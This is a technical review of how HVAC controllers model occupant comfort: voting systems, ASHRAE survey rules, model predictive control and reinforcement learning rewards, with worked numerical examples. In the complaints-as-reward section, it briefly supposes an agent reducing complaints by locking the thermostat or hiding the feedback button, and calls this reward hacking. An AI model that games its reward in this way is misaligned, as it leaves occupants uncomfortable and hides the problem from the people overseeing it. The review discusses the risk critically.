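Thermovote takes a lack of votes to mean that occupants are comfortable. Comfy takes a lack of requests partly as a sign that they are absent, so it lets the temperature range widen where requests are rare, which saves energy in empty conference rooms. Baker and Hoyt acknowledge that if people stopped using Comfy, it would gradually condition every occupied zone less and might make them uncomfortable. Discomfort might prompt them to click again, but only if they still believed it would help.

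Before Thermovote, 75% of the office workers were dissatisfied with their conditions, but only 56% of the participants had contacted the building's facilities staff about temperature in the past year. A manager who relied on complaints would have underestimated the problem.

Counting complaints can also distort what managers do. Sanguinetti and colleagues note that complaints add to facilities staff's workload and sometimes affect their evaluations, which gives staff a reason to heat or cool more than necessary. Making it harder to complain would also lower the count. Using the number of requests to train an automated controller could create a similar incentive (see "Comfort as a reward in reinforcement learning").

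### Satisfaction from having a control

Voting systems both change the temperature and give people a sense of control, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In the Thermovote laboratory, 80% of people were satisfied at the end, although about half or more of them did not feel neutral. Erickson and Cerpa think having some control greatly increased satisfaction.

This is a real benefit if the control works, but it becomes a problem when a designer uses satisfaction to judge whether the temperature is right, since dummy thermostats can also reduce complaints. A trial could separate the effect of having an app from the effect of changing the temperature by giving everyone the same app and connecting it to the heating for only half of them, though the researchers would have to deceive the other half. The frustration at Davis suggests that an app with no visible effect wouldn't keep people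 happy for long.

### Growing collection of bodily data

Thermovote stored votes without names, but a personal comfort model needs to link each vote to the person who cast it and to where that person was. The location is hard to establish. In *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020), 30 people cast 4,378 votes on temperature, light and noise in two weeks, but the researchers could match only 1,474 of them to the building's sensors. The obvious way to match more votes is to track people more closely.

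The Singapore study used location data from phones as well as heart rate and skin temperature. Li and colleagues suggest storing each person's thermal profile on a phone, so that a room could adjust when that person arrives. Each of these additions by designers serves a reasonable aim, but together they give a heating system a record of people's bodies and movements.

In the Singapore study, location contributed little to predictions of comfort, and information about clothing and activity did not significantly improve them. Accuracy levelled off after about 300 answers. A designer could use such results to decide when to stop collecting data. If the instruction were to predict comfort as accurately as possible, even a small gain would justify collecting more.

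### ASHRAE's rules on control and surveys

ASHRAE's Standard 55 has addressed some of these problems through documentation and questionnaires. According to the American National Standards Institute, the 2020 edition requires designers to use a set of classification levels to document how much control occupants have over their thermal environment. This treats occupant control as a feature of the building, separate from the temperature it produces.

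One of two further changes that ASHRAE approved on 31 August 2026 is an optional question about thermal disposition (whether a person usually feels colder or hotter than others). Researchers already asked it in various forms, and ASHRAE wants a common wording so that they can compare results. The question needs no sensors, and giving personal heaters to people who say they usually feel colder reduces the need to combine conflicting votes.

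The second change concerns how many people must answer a comfort survey. For a population of $P$ people, the minimum is now

$$n = \frac{96}{1 + 95/P}$$

The number 96 is the sample size needed in a very large population for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence ($1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.1^2 \approx 96$). The denominator reduces the required size for smaller populations.

The old rule depended on how many people the surveyor had invited. With more than 45, over 35% had to respond. With 20 to 45, at least 15 had to respond, and with fewer than 20, the minimum was 80%. If the surveyor invites everyone, the two rules compare as follows:

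| Population | Old minimum | New minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 17 |
| 40 | 15 | 29 |
| 100 | 36 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 351 | 88 |
| 5,000 | 1,751 | 94 |

The new rule requires more responses than the old one in buildings with up to about 180 people and far fewer in large buildings. ASHRAE describes the old rule as a rule of thumb that often required more responses than necessary in large buildings. That is correct if respondents are a random sample, but if uncomfortable occupants are more likely to reply, the margin of error does not account for the bias. In a building of 1,000 people, 88 dissatisfied occupants could meet the new minimum by themselves, and the survey would show 100% dissatisfaction when the true figure might be below 9%.

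## Comfort as a constraint in model predictive control

Thermostats and voting systems increase cooling only after the afternoon sun has warmed the sensor or made an occupant uncomfortable. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building and a weather forecast to plan the next several hours in advance. The controller carries out the first step of the plan, then plans again from new measurements. It usually minimises energy use or cost, with comfort as a constraint rather than the objective.

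### The problem for one zone

In summer, the controller chooses how much heat $q_k$ to remove from the zone in each time step $k$. It looks for the plan with the lowest cost,

$$\min_{q_0,\dots,q_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} p_k\, q_k\, \Delta t$$

subject to three conditions:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\left[\frac{T_{out,k} - T_k}{R} + Q_{inside,k} + Q_{sun,k} - q_k\right]$$

$$T_{min} \le T_k \le T_{max}$$

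$$0 \le q_k \le q_{max}$$

The first condition is the heat balance of a zone over time steps of length $\Delta t$, the second is the comfort band, and the third is the capacity of the equipment. The controller needs forecasts of the outdoor temperature, sunlight, the heat from people and machines, and the price $p_k$ of removing a unit of heat.

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on trials in real buildings. Two-thirds of the MPC papers used linear models, mostly resistor-and-capacitor ones. Time steps were typically 5 to 60 minutes long, and forecasts covered 2 to 24 hours.

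### Pre-cooling before an expensive afternoon

The zone from the heat-balance example has a resistance of 0.02 degrees per watt and a capacitance of 2 million joules per degree. It is 34 °C outside, and people, machines and the sun supply 500 watts of heat. The comfort band is 23 to 26 °C, ISO's range for desk work in summer clothing. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat costs 5 cents before 2 p.m. and 20 cents from then until 5 p.m., when everyone goes home. The equipment can remove up to 3,000 watts.

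At 26 °C, 8/0.02 = 400 watts come in through the envelope, so holding that temperature means removing 900 watts. The cheapest plan holds the room at 26 °C until about 1:11 p.m., then runs the cooling at full power to reach 23 °C at 2 p.m., when the price rises and the cooling switches off. The room warms back to 26 °C by about 3:43 p.m., and the controller holds it there until 5 p.m.

| | Hold 26 °C | Pre-cool to 23 °C |
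|---|---|---|
| Heat removed, 1:11 to 2 p.m. | 0.74 kWh | 2.47 kWh |
| Heat removed, 2 to 5 p.m. | 2.70 kWh | 1.16 kWh |
| Total | 3.44 kWh | 3.63 kWh |
| Cost | 58 cents | 36 cents |

Pre-cooling cuts the cost by 38% but removes 5% more heat, because more heat flows into a cooler room. It saves money only if the afternoon price is at least about 12% higher than the earlier one.

The controller won't necessarily carry out the whole plan. If clouds arrive at 3 p.m., the room warms more slowly than predicted, so the next calculation starts from a lower temperature and delays turning the cooling back on. Recalculating repeatedly lets MPC correct its errors, much as a thermostat does.

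### Why the room ends up at the edge of the band

With a flat price there is no reason to pre-cool, and the controller keeps this room at 26 °C all day. Each degree below that would let in another 50 watts of heat, which the equipment would have to remove. The cost always falls as the room gets warmer, so only the upper limit keeps the controller from letting the temperature rise further. In winter the cost falls as the room gets cooler, so the controller keeps it at the lower limit.

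A comfort band was originally a range within which conditions could vary without bothering occupants much. Under MPC, it works more like a setpoint. If an operator raises the upper limit to 27 °C, rooms stay at 27 °C for as long as the weather is hot.

Under the pre-cooling plan, the predicted mean vote (PMV) at the desk deep in the example office would be about -0.5 at 2 p.m. and +0.4 less than two hours later. Both are acceptable by ISO's general standard. The controller would still meet its comfort limit when the air is at 26 °C, but at the window desk, where the surroundings are 6 °C warmer than the air, PMV would reach about +1.3 and 39% of people would be dissatisfied.

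Keeping a room at the edge of the comfort band may do little harm if the band is well chosen. Arens, Humphreys and colleagues analysed surveys and found that occupants were no more satisfied in buildings with the tightest temperature range. But most of those buildings probably used conventional controllers, which tend to aim for the middle of the band. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about how people feel when a room stays at its limit for hours.

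Operating at the edge of the comfort band also makes it harder to tell how much MPC itself saves. Keeping this room at 24.5 °C, the middle of the band, requires removing 975 watts of heat. MPC keeps it at 26 °C and removes 900 watts, or 8% less. None of that saving comes from forecasting, because a thermostat set to 26 °C would achieve the same reduction.

### Hard and soft limits

The band in the equations above is a hard constraint, and sometimes no plan can satisfy it. Suppose the example zone has drifted to 28 °C while empty and somebody walks in. Even at full power the equipment needs about half an hour to reach 26 °C, so the optimisation has no solution. *Occupancy-based zone-climate control for energy-efficient buildings* (Goyal, Ingley and Barooah, 2013) adds a separate rule that heats or cools the room as hard as possible when it is outside the band and no feasible plan exists.

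Most designers use a soft constraint instead. The controller may exceed the limit by an amount $s_k$, but it pays a penalty:

$$T_k \le T_{max} + s_k, \qquad s_k \ge 0, \qquad \text{added cost per hour} = w\, s_k^2$$

A solution now always exists, because the controller can buy its way out. The weight $w$ sets an exchange rate between discomfort and money. In the example zone at the afternoon price, each degree above the limit saves 50 watts, or 1 cent an hour. The controller gains $s$ cents and pays $w s^2$, so in steady conditions it settles at

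$$s = \frac{1}{2w}$$

With a weight of 5 cents, the room runs 0.1 °C above the limit. If the price of cooling rises fivefold and the weight stays the same, the room runs 0.5 °C above it. A squared penalty always allows some violation, because the penalty for the first small violation is close to zero. At the original price, a penalty proportional to $s$ would hold the limit in this steady case as long as it exceeded 1 cent per degree per hour.

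Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, used both soft and hard constraints in an office building in Berkeley, California. They made the narrow zone temperature band (22.2 to 23.2 °C) a soft constraint and the minimum flow of outdoor air a hard one. Without that hard limit, the controller could have saved energy by cutting ventilation.

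A later test in the same building suggests that the weights have practical effects. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports lower energy use in summer 2025 than in an earlier summer, partly because the weather was milder and partly because the temperature limits had slightly less weight than before. The team had not retuned the weights for the new electricity prices. Nobody complained, which offers some reassurance, but complaints are a poor measure of discomfort.

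### PMV as a limit or a cost

A designer could replace the temperature band with a limit on Fanger's predicted mean vote, for example $-0.5 \le PMV_k \le 0.5$. The controller would then have to account for humidity and warm surfaces, but it would still hold the room at the edge of the allowed range, which in summer is a PMV of +0.5. Adding $PMV^2$ to the cost would instead pull the room towards neutral, by an amount that depends on the weight given to that term. The controller would then use some energy to correct differences that occupants can't detect.

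Either version makes the optimisation harder. With a linear model and a temperature band, the problem is convex: any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall, and standard software finds it reliably. PMV spoils this with its fourth powers, its circular formula for clothing temperature and its switch between two convection formulas. A solver may stop at a plan that is only better than its neighbours. (Fans and compressors can cause the same difficulty, so many real MPC problems are already non-convex.)

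The equation is also easy to get wrong. *Optimizing Occupant Comfort in a Room Using the Predictive Control Model* (Boicu, Stamatescu and colleagues, 2024) prints it with 0.2028 where ISO has 0.028, probably a misprint. Used as printed, the equation would be more than four times as sensitive as ISO's at desk work. The paper's controller instead estimates comfort using approximate rules about temperature, humidity, skin temperature, clothing and activity.

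The larger obstacle is that the controller would have to forecast PMV's inputs hours ahead. Goyal and colleagues avoided PMV because clothing and activity are hard to determine in real time, and instead set separate limits on temperature and humidity.

A common kind of shortcut is to replace PMV with a straight line. In the example office, with air and surfaces equally warm, the line is roughly

$$PMV \approx 0.3\,(T - 24.7)$$

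PMV limits of ±0.5 then become a temperature band again, from 23.0 to 26.4 °C. The optimisation is easy, but the controller loses most of what PMV was supposed to add.

The clothing value matters more when PMV is a constraint than when it is only used to rate a room. An operator who enters 1 clo instead of 0.5 lowers ISO's recommended minimum from 23 to 20 °C, and in winter the optimiser will hold the room at 20 °C.

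### Limits learned from occupants

If the band decides what people get, it makes sense to ask them where it should be. Turney, ElBsat and colleagues (2019), in *Building Control System With Automatic Comfort Constraint Generation*, describe one way in a patent application for Johnson Controls, the company that Warren Johnson founded. Their controller collects evidence of comfort from any of four sources:

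- changes that occupants make to the thermostat
- votes
- experiments, in which the controller moves the room to a trial setpoint and then surveys the people in it
- cameras that look for visible signs of discomfort

A model, such as a neural network, relates this evidence to room conditions, the time of day, the day of the week and the weather, then produces upper and lower temperature limits that vary over time. A separate calculation finds the cheapest way to run the equipment while keeping the room within those limits. When someone is uncomfortable, the controller can update the model. In one version, the limits must stay at least 2 °C apart so that a few complaints can't narrow the range to a single temperature.

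The application describes a design and gives no trial results. Its main attraction is that the comfort band can reflect the people in the building, including someone whose desk gets too much sun. However, the controller learns most about a comfort limit by approaching it, and the cost calculation already pushes the temperature in that direction. If the controller takes a lack of complaints as comfort, it will choose the cheapest temperature that draws none, even when people are uncomfortable but have given up complaining.

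The experiments and cameras deliberately expand the system's role, since it now changes the room to learn about people and watches them to see the result. As described, though, one part of the system estimates what people accept and another minimises cost within that estimate. If a designer merged the two parts and let the system choose experiments by how much money they might save, it would have an incentive to look for tolerance and overlook discomfort.

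### What happened in occupied buildings

*Trial results from a model predictive control and optimisation system* (West, Ward and Wall, 2014) describes an Australian trial of a simpler version of learned limits. Over two winter months, the system minimised running cost and carbon emissions in two offices while keeping predicted discomfort within an acceptable range. Every occupant had a feedback tool on their computer, and their answers corrected errors in the comfort model. CSIRO, the national science agency behind the trial, has since commercialised its control technology as OptiCOOL, which also uses occupant feedback.

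The OptiControl project ran MPC for seven months in a fully occupied Swiss office. Sturzenegger and colleagues (2016) found in *Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* that it worked reliably and kept people comfortable. Their comparison with standard control came from simulations. Blum and colleagues list the saving as 17%.

Blum and colleagues switched between MPC and the existing controls roughly every other week from October to December 2020, which gave 31 days of one and 27 of the other. Zanetti and colleagues continued in the same building until 2025, with electricity prices that changed hourly.

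| Trial | Compared with | Saving | Evidence on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Existing controls | 19% and 32% of energy | Occupants' satisfaction did not change substantially |
| Sturzenegger and colleagues | Simulated standard controls | 17% of energy | Good in the building, better than standard control in simulation |
| Blum and colleagues | Existing controls, alternating weeks | About 40% of energy | Zone temperatures compared with setpoints |
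| Zanetti and colleagues, 2023–24 | Improved existing controls | 45% of energy, an estimated 61% of annual cost | Zone temperatures, as a soft limit |

The Australian trial has the strongest evidence on comfort because it used people's own reports. In Berkeley, Blum and colleagues measured how far each zone's temperature went outside its heating and cooling setpoints and found no significant increase overall. They ran the test during the pandemic, when few people were in the building.

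Their average also hides zones that were worse off, the same problem as with the two desks but on a larger scale. To simplify the model, they merged the zones on two floors into four groups and gave each group one temperature, weighting the building's core and perimeter equally. In one group, the warmest afternoon readings were about 1 °C higher under MPC, and zones already too warm from the sun could get even warmer.

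How much MPC saves depends heavily on the controls it replaces. The old Berkeley controls ran the fans at nearly constant speed around the clock, partly to protect computer rooms on the office floors, and most of the 40% saving came from slowing the fans in mild weather. After the first trial, the building's staff added occupancy schedules and better fan control to the conventional controls, but MPC still saved 45% against this improved baseline.

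These figures are high by the standards of the field. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers they reviewed used methods that could make the savings unreliable, usually by exaggerating them. They see three main causes:

- **Simulated baselines.** The errors in a building model are often as large as the saving itself, and researchers can unintentionally tune the model to make the old controls look worse.
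- **Control of only part of a building.** A zone that runs cooler in winter draws heat from its neighbours, whose heating bills go up. Tests on parts of commercial buildings reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings.
- **Short tests.** A controller can run down the heat stored in the walls and leave the old system to replace it afterwards.

Commercial tests that avoided all three saved an average of 15% of energy and 13% of cost, weighted by test length. The cost average comes from only six tests. The Australian results are consistent with the warning about short tests, since the 32% figure came from 10 days of testing and the 19% figure from 51, although the buildings were different.

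Unexpected events showed how much MPC depends on the limits entered into it. When a wildfire led operators in Berkeley to shut the outdoor air dampers, MPC kept planning to use outdoor air and malfunctioned. The team then added a wildfire mode that set the permitted outdoor air to zero. In spring 2025, several cooling compressors failed. After engineers entered the lower capacity, the controller flushed the building with cold air all night to prepare for a warm day. This reduced midday discomfort but overcooled some zones.

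Companies are still developing the method. In August 2026 Trane Technologies announced a system that pre-cools buildings within "predefined comfort parameters" before prices peak. The company reported energy savings of up to 19% in early testing, about three percentage points better than its subsidiary's existing algorithms. Field trials are still to come.

### How much a simple rule can do

Goyal and colleagues asked whether the planning was worth the trouble. They simulated one office room, based on a university building in Florida, in cold, hot and mild weather, and compared three controllers with a conventional one that assumed a fixed schedule:

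- A simple feedback rule widened the temperature band and cut the airflow whenever a sensor showed that the room was empty. It saved 42 to 59% of the energy.
- MPC with the same sensor, planning 30 minutes ahead, saved 45 to 59%.
- MPC with a perfect 24-hour forecast of when the room would be occupied saved 53 to 61%.

None of the controllers caused much discomfort. The feedback rule was the worst, with an average violation of less than 0.03 °C over the day. Without information about when people will return, MPC can't let the room temperature drift far, so it behaves roughly like the feedback rule.

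Even the perfect forecast added little, because ASHRAE's 2010 ventilation standard set a hard minimum for outdoor air in empty rooms to protect air quality. When Goyal and colleagues removed that minimum, the saving with a perfect forecast rose to about 80%.

Every controller saved a lot of energy partly because the baseline supplied enough air for about five people to a room that held one. The simulations also minimised energy rather than cost, so MPC could not benefit from planning ahead for high afternoon prices. The study is good evidence for using occupancy sensors in ordinary offices with flat prices, but it doesn't show that a simple rule would do as well as MPC in a heavy building where the price changes every hour.

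### The cost of the model

The first Berkeley installation took about 239 person-days: 79 for modelling, 70 for preparation and data collection, 60 for deployment and 30 for software. Most of the team had never done this kind of work before, and the later projects in the same building took 88 and 27 person-days. A company could probably get faster with practice, but each new building has its own sensors, faults and data formats.

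Khabbazi and colleagues found information on such costs in only 13 of the 104 papers. One system needed $975 of control hardware and paid back the cost of its infrastructure in 13 heating months. Sturzenegger and colleagues, however, concluded that for buildings like theirs, savings on running costs probably did not justify the initial investment. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) argue that researchers should now concentrate on demonstrating the business case.

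The effort of building a model also affects how well a controller can represent comfort. Blum and colleagues note that a model with more zones would help with the rooms that overheated, but would take more work to build. Setting a comfort limit for each desk would require predicting the conditions at each one. Designers who use one average air temperature often do so to reduce the modeling work, and people near sunny windows are less comfortable as a result.

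## Comfort as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of RL in buildings to work by Mozer in 1998, and cites studies in which an agent needed 20 to 50 days to learn an acceptable strategy. To avoid experimenting on occupants for that long, researchers usually train agents in simulated buildings.

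A reinforcement learning (RL) controller trained in simulation doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but somebody still has to build the simulator. Boitel and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* that RL therefore depends on a building model, as model predictive control (MPC) does, though less visibly.

An MPC designer can state a comfort band as a limit, but a standard RL agent learns only from its reward. The designer therefore has to combine comfort and energy use into a single number and choose how much weight to give each.

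### States, actions and reward

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, describe a typical set-up. They simulated a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, as eight zones that share one outdoor heating and cooling unit. Every ten minutes, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It receives the **state**, which here is 84 numbers. They include the time, the weather, the power in use, and the temperature, humidity, setpoints and number of occupants in each zone.
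2. It chooses an **action**, which is a heating setpoint between 15 and 23 °C and a cooling setpoint between 23 and 30 °C for each zone.
3. It receives a **reward**, which is always zero or negative:

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_i)$$

Here $P$ is the power the equipment uses. The comfort penalty $c(T_i)$ is zero while zone $i$ is between 20 and 26 °C, and otherwise equals the number of degrees outside that band. The energy weight $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, and the constants $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ put watts and degrees on a common scale.

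The agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with the reward at each step counting 1% less than the one before. A reward 69 steps later, about eleven and a half hours, counts half as much as an immediate one. Because later rewards still count, the agent has a reason to cool a room before a hot afternoon.

Once a room is within the comfort range, the comfort penalty stops falling, so the agent gets no more reward at 23 °C than at 25 °C. It can still reduce the energy penalty by using less energy, until the equipment is off.

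### How a small violation can pay

The zone from the MPC example shows what the weights do. When it is 34 °C outside, the equipment has to remove 900 watts of heat to hold the room at 26 °C, and 50 watts less for each degree warmer. Suppose that the heat removed stands for energy use, that $\lambda_E$ is 0.01 per watt and that $\lambda_T$ is 1 per degree. The reward at each step is then:

| Room temperature | Heat removed | Reward with energy weight 0.5 | Reward with energy weight 0.75 |
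|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 900 W | -4.50 | -6.75 |
| 27 °C | 850 W | -4.75 | -6.63 |
| 30 °C | 700 W | -5.50 | -6.25 |

With equal weights, the first degree above the band reduces the energy penalty by 0.25 but increases the comfort penalty by 0.50, so the agent gets the highest reward at 26 °C. With an energy weight of 0.75, the same degree reduces the energy penalty by 0.375 and increases the comfort penalty by 0.25, so the agent gets a higher reward by exceeding the band.

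Because the penalty grows linearly, each further degree of warming adds the same amount to the agent's reward. The agent would therefore let the room warm to the highest available setpoint, which is 30 °C in Ziadi and colleagues' set-up. Without that cap, it would do best to switch the cooling off and let the room drift to 44 °C. The behaviour flips at an energy weight of two-thirds, so raising the weight from 0.65 to 0.68 could move a room that never leaves the comfort band permanently outside it.

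The tipping point also depends on the building. If the walls let through twice as much heat, each degree saves twice as much energy, and the tipping point is a weight of 0.5. The relative importance of comfort and energy therefore depends on the scaling constants and the walls as well as the weights, so equal weights do not mean that the two matter equally.

### The 2024 benchmark

Manjavacas and colleagues tested three RL algorithms on a reward of this kind with equal weights. They simulated a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, each in a hot, a mixed and a cool climate, and trained every agent on 20 simulated years. They compared the agents with rule-based controllers, which follow fixed instructions written by an engineer.

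An agent did gain by exceeding its limits, but this was in the data centre, where the band of 18 to 27 °C protects equipment. The agent, which used the TD3 algorithm, earned a better reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates. It saved a lot of power by running close to the upper limit and often slightly over it. In the hot climate it exceeded 27 °C by less than 0.7 °C and never fell below 18 °C, so a count of violations alone would make its temperature control look much worse than it was.

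In the office, where the limits did concern people, no agent earned a better reward than the rules. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that keeps some randomness in its choices to encourage exploration, came closest. In the mixed climate, its temperatures strayed up to about 1.6 °C above the band and 2.4 °C below it. The larger deviations came in summer, when the band rose from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C and the agent did not adjust. This looks more like poor learning than a useful trade of comfort for energy savings, since cooling an office below its summer minimum wastes energy.

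The office rules are an odd baseline. According to the paper, they set heating to 26 °C and cooling to 29 °C from June to September, a range above the comfort band that the benchmark used for those months. The winning controller may therefore also have earned some of its reward by keeping rooms warm.

Manjavacas and colleagues also varied the weights, and violations fell most when the comfort weight rose from 25% to 50%. Further increases had less effect. In the office in hot weather, an agent trained on comfort alone did slightly worse than one with a comfort weight of 75%, apparently because both had reached the equipment's limits. In the paper's equation $\omega$ is the weight on energy, but in this experiment it is the weight on comfort, so anyone copying these weights should check which is meant.

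### Changes to the reward since 2024

Ziadi and colleagues kept the straight-line penalty, and their results show that the outcome also depends on the learning algorithm. They trained agents with SAC and with PPO, which limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in one update. With PPO, at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time, and energy use was 2.4% lower than with a rule-based controller. With SAC, energy use was 27.6% lower than with the rule-based controller, but at least one zone was outside the band 37.8% of the time. The rule-based controller left at least one zone outside the band 46.6% of the time, partly because it was designed not to react until a zone was half a degree outside.

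Much of the discomfort under SAC occurred in one crowded zone. That zone accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the band over the year, an average of 1.2 °C at any hour. A reward that sums discomfort across zones allows this, because the total is the same whether the discomfort is spread over eight zones or concentrated in one.

Another team led by Manjavacas changed the energy term. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, used

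$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+C}} \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_C\,C$$

where $C$ is the average number of degrees by which the zones are outside their comfort bands. When people are uncomfortable, $C$ is large and energy counts for less, so the agent can heat a cold room without much penalty.

The discount can also backfire, because discomfort lowers the penalty for energy use. In the example zone with equal weights, the original reward was highest at 26 °C. With the discount, it rises from -4.50 at 26 °C to -3.51 at 27 °C and -3.31 at 28 °C, then falls. If the energy constant is ten times smaller, the reward is again highest at 26 °C. A designer who adopts this formula would need to check it against the building's actual power use.

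Other researchers have changed the reward weights or the way the agent learns. In *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) let the balance between comfort and energy shift with the outdoor temperature. Their agent did about as well as MPC in a simulated house in winter. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) dealt with the delay between an action and its effect by training a model to predict what would happen if the equipment stayed as it was. The agent compares each possible change with that prediction. In simulation, the agent used 11.2% less energy than the best competing methods, with 44.2% less discomfort.

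### PIRS: a comfort score based on the weather

A temperature band leaves out humidity, radiant heat and clothing, so an obvious improvement is to reward Fanger's predicted mean vote (PMV) instead. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) did this in *PIRS*, short for physics-informed reward shaping. They used CityLearn, a simulator for groups of buildings, with five homes that each have an air conditioner and a battery. One SAC agent controlled all five. Its reward had three parts, for energy use, comfort and the cost or carbon intensity of electricity from the grid. The comfort part was

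$$r_{comfort} = 1 - \frac{|PMV|}{3}$$

This gives 1 for a neutral vote and 0 for a vote of -3 or +3. The program assumed an activity level of 1.2 met, with clothing of 0.5 clo from June to September and 1 clo in other months.

The version of CityLearn they used does not report the indoor air temperature. Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature instead.

The comfort score still used the ISO equation for PMV, but its main input was outdoor temperature instead of room temperature. At 5 °C outdoors, with surfaces at the same temperature, 50% humidity and winter clothing, PMV is about -3.6 and the comfort score is -0.2. The score would be the same whether the living room was at 15 or 22 °C. The agent could charge a battery or, where the simulator allowed it, adjust the heating and cooling, but neither action could change the outdoor temperature.

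The paper doesn't mention that the comfort term could therefore hardly guide the agent. If no action can change a term, it adds the same amount to the reward for every action and can't affect which action is best. It can only make the reward noisier and learning harder.

Zaregarizi and Yavari compared a rule-based controller with four learned ones. They trained each learned controller five times, for 50,000 hourly steps (about 5.7 simulated years). The table gives the averages relative to the rule-based controller, and lower is better. Ramping measures how sharply electricity demand rises and falls.

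| Controller | Weights on energy, comfort and grid | Comfort term | Cost | Carbon | Electricity | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Manual | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Distance from a setpoint band | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| Energy only | 1, 0, 0 | None | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| Simple comfort | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Distance from 21 °C | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
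| PIRS | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | PMV | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

Every learned controller cost more to run than the rule-based controller. The hand-made reward did slightly better than PIRS on all five measures. The gaps in cost and carbon are a little larger than one standard deviation, although Zaregarizi and Yavari describe the two rewards as equal to within that margin. None of the measures is comfort, so the results could not show whether using PMV made occupants more comfortable.

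PIRS clearly beat the energy-only and simple-comfort rewards. Zaregarizi and Yavari credit the physics in its comfort term, but a likelier explanation is its larger weight on the grid term, which penalises using power when it is expensive. PIRS and the manual reward both gave this term a weight of 0.2, while the two weaker rewards gave it 0.1 or nothing.

Zaregarizi and Yavari state that they used outdoor temperature in place of indoor temperature, and call this a deliberate first approximation. They argue that outdoor conditions affect indoor ones, which makes outdoor temperature the strongest signal available at every step. They add that the comparison between PMV and the manual reward remains fair because all the learned controllers used the same substitute. They also acknowledge that the substitution exaggerates discomfort in midsummer and midwinter, and say the next step is to repeat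 the work with indoor temperatures.

The first argument would be reasonable for a forecast, where a correlated quantity can help, but not for a reward, which has to respond to what the agent does. The second argument raises a further problem. If the manual comfort term also used outdoor temperature, the experiment compared two signals that the agent couldn't influence, and because all the other weights were the same, the two agents had practically the same task.

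The comfort score in PIRS was meant to combine all six comfort factors and had a clear target of zero PMV, but because one sensor was missing, it did not respond to conditions in the room. A wall thermostat measures too little, but its reading does change when the heating comes on. Running the simulated heating at full power, then switching it off, and checking whether the comfort score changed would have revealed the problem before training.

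### Complaints as a reward

Another option is to penalize the agent when occupants express discomfort. Korkusuz (2024) tested this in a master's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*. A simulated person in a simulated room occasionally adjusted the thermostat, and the agent received -1 for each adjustment and 0 otherwise. A second agent received $-|PMV|$ as its reward. Both agents controlled only the temperature setpoint.

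The person is itself a formula based on PMV. With the thesis's default settings and the rate of complaint used for training, the chance of a complaint in any 15 minutes is

$$p = 0.1\left(e^{PMV-2} + e^{-PMV-2}\right)$$

The agent trained on PMV held the room at about 21 °C and kept PMV within ±0.2. The agent trained on complaints kept PMV within ±0.6 and settled at about 25 °C, although the person was dressed warmly enough to prefer 20 to 22 °C.

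Complaints are a weak reward signal. The formula gives about 2.6 complaints a day at a PMV of zero and about 3.1 at 0.6, so the agent had to detect a difference of one complaint every two days among complaints that arrive at random. The reward also discarded the most useful information in each complaint, which was whether the person wanted the temperature to go up or down, as shown by how they adjusted the thermostat.

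The agent did worse when Korkusuz then removed the complaints that occurred in perfect conditions, although this should have made the signal cleaner. Its setpoint was about 28 °C, and PMV was up to 1 from neutral. The occupant hardly ever complains near neutral, so the agent had very little to learn from. Voting systems have the same problem when an occupant doesn't vote.

Because the simulated person follows PMV, the thesis can't show whether complaints would represent a real person better than PMV does. It does show how much information is lost between a person's comfort and their use of a thermostat. Its preliminary tests also give a reason not to add sensors by default, since control was less precise when the agent received more measurements than the four environmental ones it finally used.

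In this design the agent could reduce complaints only by changing the temperature. An agent that could also lock the thermostat or hide the feedback button would have an easier way to earn the same reward. AI researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking (see "Narrow and open-ended objectives compared").

### Rewards from wearable sensors

A personal comfort model can supply a reward at every step without waiting for complaints. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used existing data from 14 people who had worn sensors for heart rate and skin temperature and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. The team trained a model for each person to predict these answers. The agent's reward was the predicted probability that the person wanted no change, minus penalties for large adjustments, frequent switching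 and energy use.

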